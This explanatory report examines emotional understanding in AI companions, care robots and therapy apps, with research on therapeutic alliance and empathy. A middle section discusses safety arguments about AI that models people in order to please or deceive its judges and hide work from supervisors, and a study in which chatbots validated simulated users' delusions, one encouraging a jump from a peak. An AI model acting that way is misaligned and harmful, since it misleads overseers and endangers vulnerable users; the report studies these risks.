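# Emotional understanding in AI companions, caregivers and therapists, and what clinical manuals can supply

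## What is emotional understanding, and which AI systems are meant to have it?

Emotional understanding is the ability to work out what another person feels and why, and to use that to choose a fitting response. It does not imply feeling anything oneself. Friends, nurses and therapists rely on it, and companies now sell software for jobs where it seems to matter, such as keeping people company, helping older people live at home, and talking users through anxiety and low mood. Most current products run on large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Whether such products need emotional understanding, and what text a model would have to be trained on to acquire it, are open questions.

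Many people already turn to AI for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found in a February 2026 survey that 10% of US adults ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 27%, but it covers only adults who use the internet and counts a wider range of behaviour, such as confiding in a chatbot or rehearsing a difficult conversation with it. A third of that group consider the AI a friend. The Elon survey asked about ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, which are general assistants, so a lot of emotional support comes from products that weren't designed mainly to provide it.

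### Three roles

Luka, Inc. launched Replika, one of the oldest companion apps, in 2017 and now advertises more than 42 million users worldwide. Users create a character and talk to it by text, voice or video call, and the app keeps a long-term memory of what matters to them. The company presents Replika as an AI friend that complements rather than replaces human relationships. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, says the character can be a friend, sibling, mentor or romantic partner, and that its mood depends on what users say, how often they get in touch and how many gifts they buy it.

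ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, is a voice-operated robot for elder care that looks like a small table lamp with a swivelling head. It starts conversations, checks in daily and gives reminders about medicines and appointments. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*, it also gets users to complete short questionnaires on depression and anxiety, and it can alert clinicians when a change in someone's condition calls for an assessment. It takes on some of the monitoring, reminding and talking involved in care, but none of the physical work of nursing. Thousands of American homes have one. Pluribus News' *As America’s population ages, states are looking to AI* reported that Washington was the first state to let Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, pay for the device. The University of Texas Medical Branch's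 *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026) announces a study in which people of 65 and over will live with the robot for about eight weeks, partly to find out whether they want it.

The third role is therapy, where labels can be unclear. When Slingshot AI launched its phone app Ash, HLTH (2025), a health-industry events company, published a co-founder's promise that the app would take users on a "therapeutic journey". In slides for the US Food and Drug Administration, Slingshot AI calls Ash a wellbeing app for daily struggles. Ash tells users that it is not a therapist, and Slingshot AI warns on its website that the app is not for crises and does not diagnose or treat disorders. This report counts Ash as a therapy tool because of how the company trained it and what people use it for.

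Other tools are more closely tied to clinical care. Limbic offers British health services an assistant for patients waiting for therapy or already in it, and the human therapist can see what the patient enters. According to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Dartmouth College's Therabot was the first generative chatbot (one that composes its replies instead of picking from a script) to show clinical results in a published trial.

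### Four abilities

Suppose that a widower of 74 types to one of these systems: "I'm fine. I've just stopped bothering with dinner."

He would be an unusual chatbot user. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that only 2% of Americans aged 65 and over use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 20% of those under 30. A man like him may be more likely to encounter such a system because a health plan or a state agency put one in his kitchen, in which case he would say the words aloud.

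Emotional understanding starts with recognising the emotion. The only word in the message that describes his state is "fine", so a program that relied on vocabulary alone would classify him as content. But "stopped" and "bothering" imply that he used to make dinner and that it no longer seems worth the effort. A careful reader would suspect low mood or loneliness without being sure, since some people just lose interest in dinner.

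Inferring the cause takes more knowledge. Perhaps his wife did the cooking, or he sees no point in laying the table for one. Perhaps a new medicine has taken away his appetite, his dentures hurt, or money is short. Part of the task is theory of mind, which means tracking what other people believe and want. He may write "I'm fine" so that nobody worries, or while half hoping that somebody asks. He may wrongly believe that missing dinner does no harm at his age. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) tested language models' theory of mind with short stories about white lies, double bluffs, misunderstandings and attempts to persuade. The message also leaves out the most useful fact, that he is a widower. The system must get that from a profile or an earlier conversation, because general knowledge about people can't supply it.

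Choosing a response is a further skill, and there is some direct evidence that being able to recognize emotions does not guarantee it. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues coded the responses of 17 licensed therapists and a set of popular chatbots to the same two scripted scenarios. Therapists and chatbots put the client's emotions into words equally often, 1.4 times per interaction on average. But the therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times and made 3 suggestions, while the chatbots asked 3.4 times, made 7.4 suggestions and used more than three times as many words. The exact counts should not be applied to current models, because the chatbots date from May 2024 and the script continued in the same way whatever anyone wrote. In the widower's case, a therapist might ask how long this has been going on,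 while a chatbot might list five easy meals for one.

The last ability is to feel something oneself. His daughter might read the message, feel a pang and drive over. Her feeling gives her a reason to visit and to ring again the next day, but over months it may also wear her out. Researchers disagree about whether an AI system needs any counterpart to such feelings.

Williams and Rosman use the standard terms from psychology. Cognitive empathy means identifying another person's emotion and its cause, which covers the recognising and the inferring. Affective empathy means feeling something in response. Neither term covers the reply, which is all the widower sees. Expressed empathy is what he reads or hears of another's understanding and concern. It can occur with very little of either, since "That sounds really hard" fits almost any message, but it may still do some good. Lucas LaFreniere,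 a psychologist at Skidmore College, argues in Axios' *The robot empathy divide* that clients who perceive empathy benefit from it, though he adds that for many people the effect vanishes at the first glitch.

### One message, three good replies

A companion has time and no particular agenda. It might write, "Cooking for one can feel like a lot of fuss. Who did the cooking at your place?" and let him talk about his wife if he wants to. If the product is meant to complement his other relationships, it should also ask at some point who he used to eat with and whether any of them are still around.

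For a care aid, the same sentence is primarily a report about food. A good reply asks how many evenings he has missed, whether he had lunch, and whether he is supposed to take his evening tablets with a meal. The most important part of the response may happen outside the conversation, when the system logs the change, offers the depression questionnaire and alerts a nurse. A kind reply with no follow-up would be a failure from a care aid, though it might be good from a companion.

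A therapy tool has to find out what the missing dinners mean to him and then help him do something about it. One way to start comes from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on the links between thoughts, feelings and actions. The tool could ask what went through his mind at six o'clock yesterday, when he would once have started cooking. It also has to consider risk, because a man who gives up on meals may also be losing the will to live. Slingshot AI's slides show how it wants Ash to respond to risk. A user who has just lost a job and a partner asks for the tallest building in Chicago. A general assistant offers sympathy and then gives the tower's name and height, while Ash first asks whether the user is having thoughts of self-harm. The company chose this example, so it shows what the company wants Ash to do but gives little evidence of how often Ash does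 it.

### How developers make and adapt a language model

A language model starts as a large collection of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers run text through it and have it assign a probability to every possible next word (or "token", which may be a fragment of a word). They then adjust the numbers slightly so that the actual next word gets a higher probability, and repeat this across an enormous body of text. After "I've just stopped bothering with", a well-trained model will give some probability to "dinner", some to "shaving" and almost none to "Saturn". A model that somehow represents what bereaved people do and say will predict their words better, so pretraining on such text favours that kind of representation, even though nobody explains grief to the model. In this report, "human model" means whatever inside the system represents how people think, feel, judge and react.

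Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, selected set of examples, such as clients' messages paired with replies that clinicians wrote or corrected. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, and a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or an automatic check scores them. The training then makes replies similar to the high-scoring ones more likely, so the results depend heavily on the scorer. If users give the highest scores to replies that agree with them, the model can become sycophantic and tell the widower that skipping dinner is a sensible choice.

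The remaining two methods don't change the model's numbers. Prompting means putting written instructions, such as "ask before you advise", before the conversation. Retrieval means looking up relevant passages in a collection and adding them to the prompt before the model answers. An app's memory often works much the same way, and that is probably how a system would get the information that the man's wife has died.

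Ash went through the whole sequence. *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on a collection that includes more than 100,000 hours of anonymised transcripts, then fine-tuning on clinicians' annotations. Hull and Zhang work for Slingshot AI. According to HLTH, the fine-tuning covered when to challenge a user and when to end a conversation, and reinforcement learning followed. A separate safety filter checks replies before they go out and can replace them. The transcripts are an unusual resource, but at ordinary speaking speed 100,000 hours comes to roughly a billion words, and large models typically pretrain on trillions. It seems very likely that Ash also learned much of its English and its model of people from ordinary text.

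Developers can use a treatment manual, the written guide from which a therapist learns to deliver a therapy, at any of these stages. "Giving a model a manual" can therefore mean including it in the pretraining text, writing fine-tuning examples from it, turning it into a scoring sheet for reinforcement learning, pasting it into the prompt or making it available for retrieval.

### Four kinds of text

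What a model can pick up about people depends first on what is in its training text. Four kinds need separating, because "scientific data" in particular can mean very different things:

- Formal data: mathematics, proofs and code. There is little here about people, and next to nothing that bears on dinner.
- Scientific data without psychology: physics, chemistry, and also physiology and pharmacology. A model could learn from these how much protein a man of 74 needs and which drugs suppress appetite.
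- Scientific data with psychology, which also takes in psychiatry and the clinical side of medicine and nursing. These texts state outright that appetite often falls in depression and after a bereavement. They mostly describe people in the third person and in groups. Treatment manuals belong here, although their sample dialogues bring in a little ordinary speech.
- General human text: novels, letters, advice columns, forums, chat. Here a model meets a great many people who wrote "I'm fine" when they were not, often along with what somebody answered and how that went down.

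Chris Mattmann, the chief data and AI officer at UCLA, told Axios that plays and fiction help equip models for emotional matters, because invented characters mirror human properties, including empathy. According to the same article, the training text also includes Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and 4chan, which contain plenty of contempt. LaFreniere regards cognitive empathy as a matter of information and knowledge. If he is right, a good enough psychology library might supply much of it.

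The question is which of these four kinds of text, with or without a manual, is enough for a companion, for a care aid and for a therapy tool. The answer may differ for each, and it depends on what "enough" means. A model can pass a written test about emotions and still write replies that raters dislike, or it can write replies that raters admire while the widower keeps skipping dinner.

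## Why would anyone build an AI that knows little about people?

Some AI safety researchers have argued for powerful AI systems that contain as little information about people as possible. They mostly had in mind future systems with broad abilities at or above the human level, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they worried might deceive their supervisors. They said little about companion apps and therapy tools, but the argument still matters for them, because the skill that helps an AI understand what a widower means by "I'm fine" also helps it work out what he can be talked into.

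### Looking good and being good

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) distinguish what people want, on reflection, from the procedures they use to judge whether they have got it, such as approving or rejecting a plan. A model of people mostly captures these procedures, so a system that has a good one may learn to satisfy the person judging it instead of doing the job well.

Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of engineers using an AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. The engineers aren't certain that the AI is safe, so they run it in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) on data from an invented city, then from stranger ones. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. The engineers must then decide whether to feed in the real city's data and build the result. Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends a lot on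 whether the AI models people. A design that looks good probably is good if the AI knows about transport but very little about the people judging its work. If it also knows what impresses them, some of the design's appeal may come from that knowledge. The engineers can't tell how much, because their own judgement is the only test they have.

Suppose an AI produces 100 designs, 30 of them good, and the judges approve 27 of the good ones. If the AI has no model of people, perhaps 7 of the 70 bad designs get through by luck, so an approved design has a 27 in 34 chance of being good, about 79%. Now suppose the AI knows how to please the judges, and 63 bad designs get through. The chance falls to 27 in 90, or 30%. The AI is no worse at engineering, but the judges' approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this using mutual information, a measure of how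 much you can learn about one thing from another. The more an AI's output reflects the auditors' own judgement, the less independent the audit is. They compare it to a student who revises from past exam papers instead of the textbook, so that her rising marks become a less and less reliable measure of how well she knows the subject.

Avoiding human models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Each time engineers reject a flawed design, adjust the AI and try again, they also select slightly for flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection to be much weaker over a few rounds of debugging than in a system that optimises for approval as it works.

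Users are usually the ones who judge a companion app, so the developer may learn little about the widower's welfare from a high rating he gives it.

Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument is that developers will introduce bugs, and that it is better to have them in a system that knows about puzzles than in one that knows what people value. In their toy example, someone gets a plus or minus sign wrong and the system pursues the opposite of its intended goal, which is much worse if the goal was human happiness. They also write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A system needs some psychology to hide its activities from its supervisors, since it has to anticipate what they will overlook.

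In a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant later clarified that by closeness he meant how hard it is for an overseer to tell two systems apart. He thought researchers might, with a lot of work, learn to distinguish an AI that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. He had almost no hope of distinguishing an AI that models people for legitimate reasons from one that models them to manipulate them. If he is right, this is a problem for AI in care, because every useful system there has to think about people.

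### Training on science alone

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to check that the model isn't reasoning about anything else. The training text would be formal data plus scientific data without psychology. The hope is that such a model would be much less able to trick people than one with detailed knowledge of how they behave.

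Hubinger thinks that even with narrow training data, the best possible STEM AI would probably develop goals that conflict with people's. He also thinks a model that considers only its sandbox might create other models that consider the world outside it. He hopes the absence of human modelling would make these problems easier to prevent.

Hubinger writes that confining a system to STEM problems could "massively limit the applicability" of advanced AI. A STEM AI might still predict how proteins fold or help cure major diseases, and for someone who mainly wants those benefits, it could be a perfectly good substitute. But it couldn't help researchers align other AI systems with human interests, because its safety depends on not thinking about humans at all. Hubinger also worries that it might lead to powerful technology, including easier ways to build more AI, without any better understanding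 of how to make that AI safe.

Companionship and therapy are even clearer losses, since a STEM AI would have little reason to doubt the widower's "fine".

### Keeping people out is hard

Kumar and Garrabrant list several reasons their approach may not work. One is that problems set by humans, even abstract puzzles, carry information about the people who set them. The description of a transit design task, for example, reveals something about where people go and what they will put up with.

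It is also hard to tell a system what to do without relying on its knowledge of people. Engineers who write down an explicit objective usually leave out something they care about, and a common remedy is to have the system infer what they meant, which requires a model of people. If the objective for the widower's care aid were "more evenings with a hot meal", it would count the meals he heats up and throws away. "Less lonely" is closer to the goal, but a system can't pursue it without some representation of what loneliness is like and how it shows.

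Shah's main objection is that developers who keep an AI ignorant of people have to give up a promising safety method. Supervisors can reward a system for its results alone, or they can also examine how it reached them and reward good reasoning. He thinks that checking the reasoning could make AI considerably safer, but a system would learn about its supervisors in order to satisfy them.

In the 2021 conversation, Shah argued that the task matters more than the source of the feedback. He guessed that feedback on its reasoning might give a physics AI ten times as much human information, though he said he had made up that figure. For a sales or marketing AI, he guessed an increase of about 1%, because the job already involves so much contact with people. Therapy and companionship surely resemble sales in this respect. A developer who avoided human feedback to keep a therapy tool ignorant of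 people would gain almost nothing, since the tool would learn about people from its clients anyway.

Shah also expected STEM AI to become less safe as it became more capable. A system far beyond human ability, if it had goals of its own, would have reason to learn about the people who might get in its way, and could do so quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever, but defended it as a neglected option that deserved more work. Shah thought methods that use human oversight were much more likely to succeed.

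### Knowing about people without imitating them

Unlike STEM AI, the similarly named "Scientist AI" is meant to model people. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) see the danger in agency, roughly the capacity to pursue goals in the world, and in training that leads AI to imitate or please people. They propose a system that explains its observations and attaches probabilities to the explanations. They argue that it can model human beings scientifically without being an agent itself. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues work at LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio is developing the idea. In *The Scientist AI*, they want the system to explain everything "from the motion of particles to human and AI behavior".

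So people stay in the training data, but the data presents them differently. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes sorting the raw text in a step called contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer code and proven mathematical results go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a communication act, a record of who said what and in what setting. The widower's message would become the fact that a man of 74 wrote, one evening, that he was fine. The system would have to estimate from the rest of the evidence whether he really was. An ordinary language model learns to continue such a message, or to reply as people do. The core of the Scientist AI, called the Predictor, learns to estimate the probability that a statement like "this man is depressed" is true.

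*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version. The Predictor outputs Q(y | x), its probability for statement y in context x. Training pushes this output towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by updating a prior on the whole dataset. The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning nothing in it may depend on what happens after somebody uses a prediction. A companion app that learns from user ratings breaks this rule, because a rating is a consequence of the reply. The Predictor could forecast that the widower would be hurt to hear he seems depressed, but its training would not have rewarded it for sparing his feelings. Bengio and colleagues cite sycophancy, which can validate the dangerous beliefs of vulnerable users, as a present-day case of misaligned AI.

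A layer of ordinary code, the scaffold, then determines whether to release an answer. It has the Predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1−p)), by more than a set threshold, the scaffold withholds it. On this scale, an increase in risk from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as one from 1% to 9%. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% risk of harm from telling the user, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

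The same check could screen a companion's replies before the widower sees them. But it would need a lot of psychology, including a decent model of grief, to estimate whether a reply will harm him. Scientist AI would therefore include the human model that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid, but it is meant to have no motive for misusing it.

It is not yet clear whether it succeeds. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, given certain assumptions. Roughly, serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers, which are very unlikely to arise by chance and which nothing in the training encourages. But they state only the requirements for contextualization and don't supply a finished algorithm. LawZero also says that the proof does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built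 on top of the Predictor.

A companion that starts conversations and nudges a widower towards a lunch club would be an agentic system of this kind. The public interface that Fornasiere and colleagues have in mind would also bar questions about the behaviour of agents, which would seem to rule out asking whether the widower is likely to stop taking his tablets. The design looks better suited to assessing risk, or to checking another model's replies, than to keeping anybody company. LawZero describes the result as not a sycophant, a schemer or a saint. It can predict that an action would violate a moral principle without caring about the principle.

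### The argument over a therapy manual

The dispute moved closer to actual care in August 2025, when the AI safety researcher Tim Hua published a small study of AI-induced psychosis, a term for reports that chatbots had reinforced users' delusions. *LLM-Induced Psychosis* (2025), a wiki entry from the following month, left open whether chatbots cause such delusions, speed up existing ones or do neither. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) calls the label an overstatement because the cases mostly involve delusions, typically without the hallucinations or disordered thought of a primary psychotic disorder.

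Hua had one model, Grok-4, play nine users whose condition worsens over twelve messages. One user, a recently divorced 45-year-old data analyst, starts with a question about prime numbers, comes to believe that primes predict everything, and finally plans to sell her house to fund a YouTube channel about them. Eleven models replied to these characters without being told that the user was another AI. Grok-4 then graded the replies on whether they recommended professional help, how firmly they pushed back and how much they confirmed the delusion.

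To compare the replies with good clinical practice, Hua also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write nine criteria based on a manual for psychosis therapy, each scored from one to five. Some concern safety and contact with friends and family. Others describe a way of talking, such as validating the person's distress without validating the belief, or "non-confrontational curiosity", asking gentle, open questions that leave room for other explanations.

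DeepSeek-v3 did worst by a wide margin. When a user said he would jump off a peak to see whether he could fly, it encouraged him. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o. The measures mostly rose and fell together, but Kimi K2 was an exception in one respect. It rejected the delusions flatly and scored well on pushback, but Hua concluded from the manual that flat rejection is a poor way to talk to someone with psychosis. The models had particular trouble with non-confrontational curiosity.

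These scores are rough. Hua is not a clinician and did the work in ten days, and AI models wrote the characters, played them, drafted the criteria and did the grading. One reader pointed out that the simulated users sent long messages with perfect spelling, while real users in these conversations often type only "yes" or "okay". The ranking of models is also out of date. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that in a later test by researchers at City University of New York and King's College London, Grok and Gemini encouraged delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model did not.

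Hua recommended that AI companies hire psychiatrists and build guidance from therapy manuals into their training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk, replied that nobody should judge general models by how well they follow therapeutic practice. He saw the manual's gentle questions as a way to move people towards the AI's opinion without letting them notice the disagreement. He would instead train a model to "blurt out" that the user is wrong. He especially disliked teaching the manual's techniques to a model that would also work on pharmaceutical research, since it might then handle the researchers as it handles patients. He doubted that therapist AIs should exist at all, but if forced to train one, he would make it a completely separate model. In *AI Craziness Notes*, Zvi Mowshowitz liked the idea of a blunt AI but doubted that the average user would like it.

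Hua agreed that separate models would be best but disagreed about how much damage some therapy guidelines would do. He argued that any training on human feedback teaches a model to adapt to the person it is talking to, so most of its skill at manipulation would come from that training. He thought that extensive practice on patients, until the model could lead them out of their illness, would teach it much more about manipulation, but that a small amount of training on written guidelines could provide much of the benefit with little of that added skill. Yudkowsky answered that if human feedback already makes models manipulative, testing the main models on therapeutic technique makes a bad situation worse. Hua took this to mean that they agreed on the harms and differed on whether the benefits outweighed them.

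The disagreement is partly about what gentle questions are for. Another participant observed that many therapists ask them without trying to lead the client to a particular conclusion, at least when the client's problems are mild. A therapist can ask the widower "Who did the cooking at your place?" without having a hidden opinion. Yudkowsky's description fits better when a therapist asks a man how he came to believe that he can fly, because that therapist does have an opinion. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hua had measurements of the size of the risk. Hua's "small amount" is a guess about how training generalises, and so is the fear that an AI taught a bedside manner will also use it in the laboratory.

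### Three options for care

A developer or regulator who takes these worries seriously could decide against care AI altogether. This fits Kumar and Garrabrant's remark that human modelling is worth doing very well or not at all. But the decision would be hard to carry out, because much emotional support already comes from general assistants. Those assistants would have to recognise distressed users and steer them towards human help, which itself takes some emotional understanding. The decision would also hurt people who have no human help within reach. Hua guessed that lightly trained models could outperform at least a fifth of the cheap, easily available therapists in the United States, though he offered no data.

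A separate care model would learn from clinicians, manuals and conversations, and would be used only for care. Slingshot AI's Ash is already something like this. Separation would keep therapeutic habits out of scientific work, and developers could deny the care model access to code, laboratories and other AI systems. It would do much less for the widower, who would still be talking to the model with the persuasive skill. The separation could also be shallow. If both models start from the same pretraining on ordinary human text, the science model keeps most of what it learned about people and lacks only the therapist's manner. To get the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, a developer would have to pretrain the science model separately, on text with few people in it. Hua didn't want companies to release a therapist model and keep the scientist model for internal use, because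 mass use reveals faults that internal use misses.

The remaining option is one general model for everything. Hua thought it should be fairly easy to train a model that acts as a therapist with some users and gives brutally honest feedback to those who ask for it. A single model also combines the pharmacology, psychology and ordinary speech needed to answer the widower's message. The risk is that it keeps the therapist's manner in other work, and offers sympathy and open questions to a chemist with a mistaken hypothesis when she needs to hear that her compound won't work.

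## How much of therapy's benefit depends on emotional understanding?

If the techniques in a therapy manual work even when nobody understands the patient, a developer could help the widower by giving them to a system with little understanding of people. Otherwise, the manual won't be enough. Psychologists were arguing about a version of this question long before chatbots, partly because the answer affects what they should teach new therapists.

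### Two accounts of why therapy works

In 1936 the psychologist Saul Rosenzweig proposed that different therapies owe much of their success to things they have in common. These things, now called common factors, include the therapist's empathy, the client's expectation of getting better, and the therapeutic alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks.

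Bruce Wampold, probably the best-known defender of this view today, calls his version the contextual model. In this model, as *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence* describes it, therapy helps people by giving them an empathic relationship, offering a believable explanation of their distress that raises their hopes, and getting them to do healthy things. The widower would benefit from talking to someone who understands him, hearing why bereaved people often let their routines go, and cooking again. It wouldn't matter much whether the explanation came from CBT or another school, as long as he believed it.

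The rival view is that most of therapy's benefit comes from specific techniques. A CBT therapist might think that the widower stays low because he has dropped the activities that used to reward him, and that he will recover when he takes them up again. The therapist's warmth would then help mainly by getting him to do so, as a doctor's good bedside manner helps mainly by getting the patient to take the tablets.

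Supporters of common factors cite trials comparing different therapies, which usually find small differences or none. Psychologists call this the Dodo bird verdict, after the character in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* who declares that everybody has won. Wampold also cites dismantling studies, in which researchers remove the ingredient supposed to matter most and find that clients do about as well without it.

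Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, in *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes*, argue that some meta-analyses do find differences between therapies, that many of the trials have methodological problems, and that equal results have other possible explanations. Aspirin and paracetamol both relieve headaches, but that doesn't make their chemistry irrelevant. Sanders (2026), in *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel*, acknowledges that the verdict that therapies work about equally well is still controversial.

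The two sides of this debate mostly agree that therapists need a method as well as warmth, but disagree about how much the method can do without the warmth. *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions* points out that common factors depend on the therapist using some credible technique. A therapist can't raise a client's hopes about a treatment without having one. McAleavey and Castonguay (2015) think common and specific factors mostly help each other and sometimes interfere with each other. Frances and Ruffalo, in Psychiatric Times' *Human Kindness Is a Key Advantage in Our Competition With Chatbot Therapists* (2026), call kindness necessary but usually not sufficient.

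### What empathy and alliance predict

Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, combined results from 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found that clients did better when their therapists showed more empathy (r = 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, found a similar correlation of 0.278 between the alliance and outcomes across 295 studies and more than 30,000 patients. Researchers often measure the alliance by asking clients how far they agree with statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other". The alliance was about as strongly linked to outcomes whether or not therapists followed a manual.

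With a correlation of 0.28, about 8% of the variation in how well clients are doing at the end of therapy goes along with differences in the alliance (0.28 × 0.28 = 0.078). If clients are split into two halves by alliance score, and both measures follow a bell curve, about 59% of the top half will do better than the median client, compared with 41% of the bottom half. That difference is noticeable, but many people recover with a therapist they don't much like.

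The 8% for empathy and the 8% for the alliance shouldn't be added together. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2018) found that the two are related, as you would expect, since people bond more easily with someone who seems to understand them.

Elliott and colleagues also found that ratings of empathy by clients, observers or therapists predicted outcomes better than tests of empathic accuracy, in which a therapist might guess what a client felt at some moment and researchers compare the guess with the client's own answer. So the impression of being understood seems to predict recovery better than the therapist's accuracy does, which looks encouraging for AI because it might give that impression fairly easily. But accuracy may matter more than these results suggest, because it is hard to measure and a noisy measure will predict outcomes poorly.

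There is also good evidence that empathic wording alone does very little. Therapists learn to make empathic reflections, which restate what the client seems to mean, such as "It sounds as if dinner doesn't feel worth the trouble any more." In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) looked at 43 samples with 2,710 clients and found a correlation of at most 0.02 between using reflections and what clients said next, how they rated the session or how they were doing after treatment. Complex reflections, which guess at something the client hasn't said, did no better than simple ones.

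These studies counted reflections without assessing their quality, so the effects of helpful and clumsy ones may have cancelled out. In a clumsy example described by Elliott and colleagues, a therapist offered a client called Paula a guess about why she felt like a failure. Paula said nothing, sighed heavily, waited almost nine more seconds and then said no. Elliott and colleagues think a therapist trained to notice such cues would have recognised the first silence and the sigh as disagreement and could have changed course. They conclude that timing, delivery and adjustment are what matter. A text chatbot can produce many reflections, but it can't hear cues such as a sigh.

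Therapists may also need to follow clients' feelings closely because working through them is part of the treatment. *Undoing Self‐Contempt in Borderline Personality Disorder* cites three meta-analyses in which clients who processed their emotions more during sessions had better outcomes, across several types of therapy.

### Does the relationship cause the improvement?

A good alliance between patient and therapist can correlate with recovery even if the relationship has no effect. A widower who has started eating and sleeping again may feel grateful and rate his therapist higher, in which case recovery improves the alliance. Or he may be a sociable man with three attentive children, who would get on with any therapist and would probably recover anyway.

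An experiment could settle this question, but researchers can't ethically assign patients to a therapist instructed to be cold, so they have had to look for less direct evidence.

One approach is to check whether the alliance or the symptoms change first. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020) reanalysed 17 datasets covering 5,350 patients during their first seven sessions in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*. They compared each patient's scores with that patient's own average, so stable differences between patients, such as general cheerfulness, couldn't distort the result. When the alliance was one standard deviation better than usual after a session, symptoms were 0.065 standard deviations lower at the next. When symptoms were one standard deviation worse than usual before a session, the alliance was 0.148 standard deviations lower after it.

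Both effects are small, and they suggest that the relationship and the symptoms influence each other. The estimated effect of symptoms is twice as large, but the two aren't directly comparable because the measurements were about 50 minutes apart in one direction and a week apart in the other. The patients also rated both the relationship and their symptoms themselves, so a good mood could have improved both scores.

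Researchers can also adjust for other explanations. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes*, compared adjusted and unadjusted correlations from 60 samples. The correlation between alliance and outcome stayed between 0.23 and 0.31 whether or not researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics at the start, or for how closely and skilfully the therapist followed the treatment. This makes it less likely that the alliance merely reflects who was less ill to begin with. But researchers can't adjust for factors they didn't measure, which may include the three attentive children.

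According to *Psychotherapy Works*, therapists who build better alliances on average also get somewhat better results. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* cites a meta-analysis in which these differences between therapists mattered more than differences among one therapist's patients. Differences in how sociable clients are can't easily explain this, because most therapists see a mix. But therapists with better techniques might also help more clients recover, and those clients' gratitude could improve the alliance. Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, describe recent findings on the question as somewhat mixed.

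*Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters* cites an analogue experiment (a simulation, not real treatment) in which a therapist's warmth and competence improved the alliance and raised people's expectations. The experiment didn't test whether anyone recovered. Overall, it seems likely that the relationship causes some of the improvement, and that the 8% also includes some improvement with other causes.

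### Following the manual, and following it well

Flückiger and colleagues' 2018 meta-analysis includes an exchange from a real CBT session, with personal details changed. The client has generalised anxiety, and the plan for session five is to review his thought diary, a standard CBT exercise. He calls it "damned silly stuff", jokes about his wild years before he married, and admits he is afraid to look honestly at that side of himself. After a pause, the therapist asks whether his wife is reading the diary. The client had thought of discussing it with her but isn't sure he should.

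A therapist can assign a diary by following a manual, but needs some understanding of people to suspect that a client won't write honestly in it if his wife might read it.

Researchers study this by having trained raters score recordings of sessions for adherence (whether the therapist does what the manual prescribes) and competence (how skilfully the therapist does it). Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, found correlations with outcome of 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, neither statistically significant. They suggested that adherence and competence may not matter much, but warned that results varied widely between studies.

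*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) updated the analysis with 62 studies. Competence predicted outcome with a correlation of 0.17, while adherence still had no significant effect. But the correlation for competence was only 0.03 in the seven studies that adjusted for some therapists getting better results in general. Webb and colleagues had already found that competence mattered less in studies that controlled for the alliance. When raters score a therapist's skill with the treatment, they may therefore be partly measuring the therapist's skill with people.

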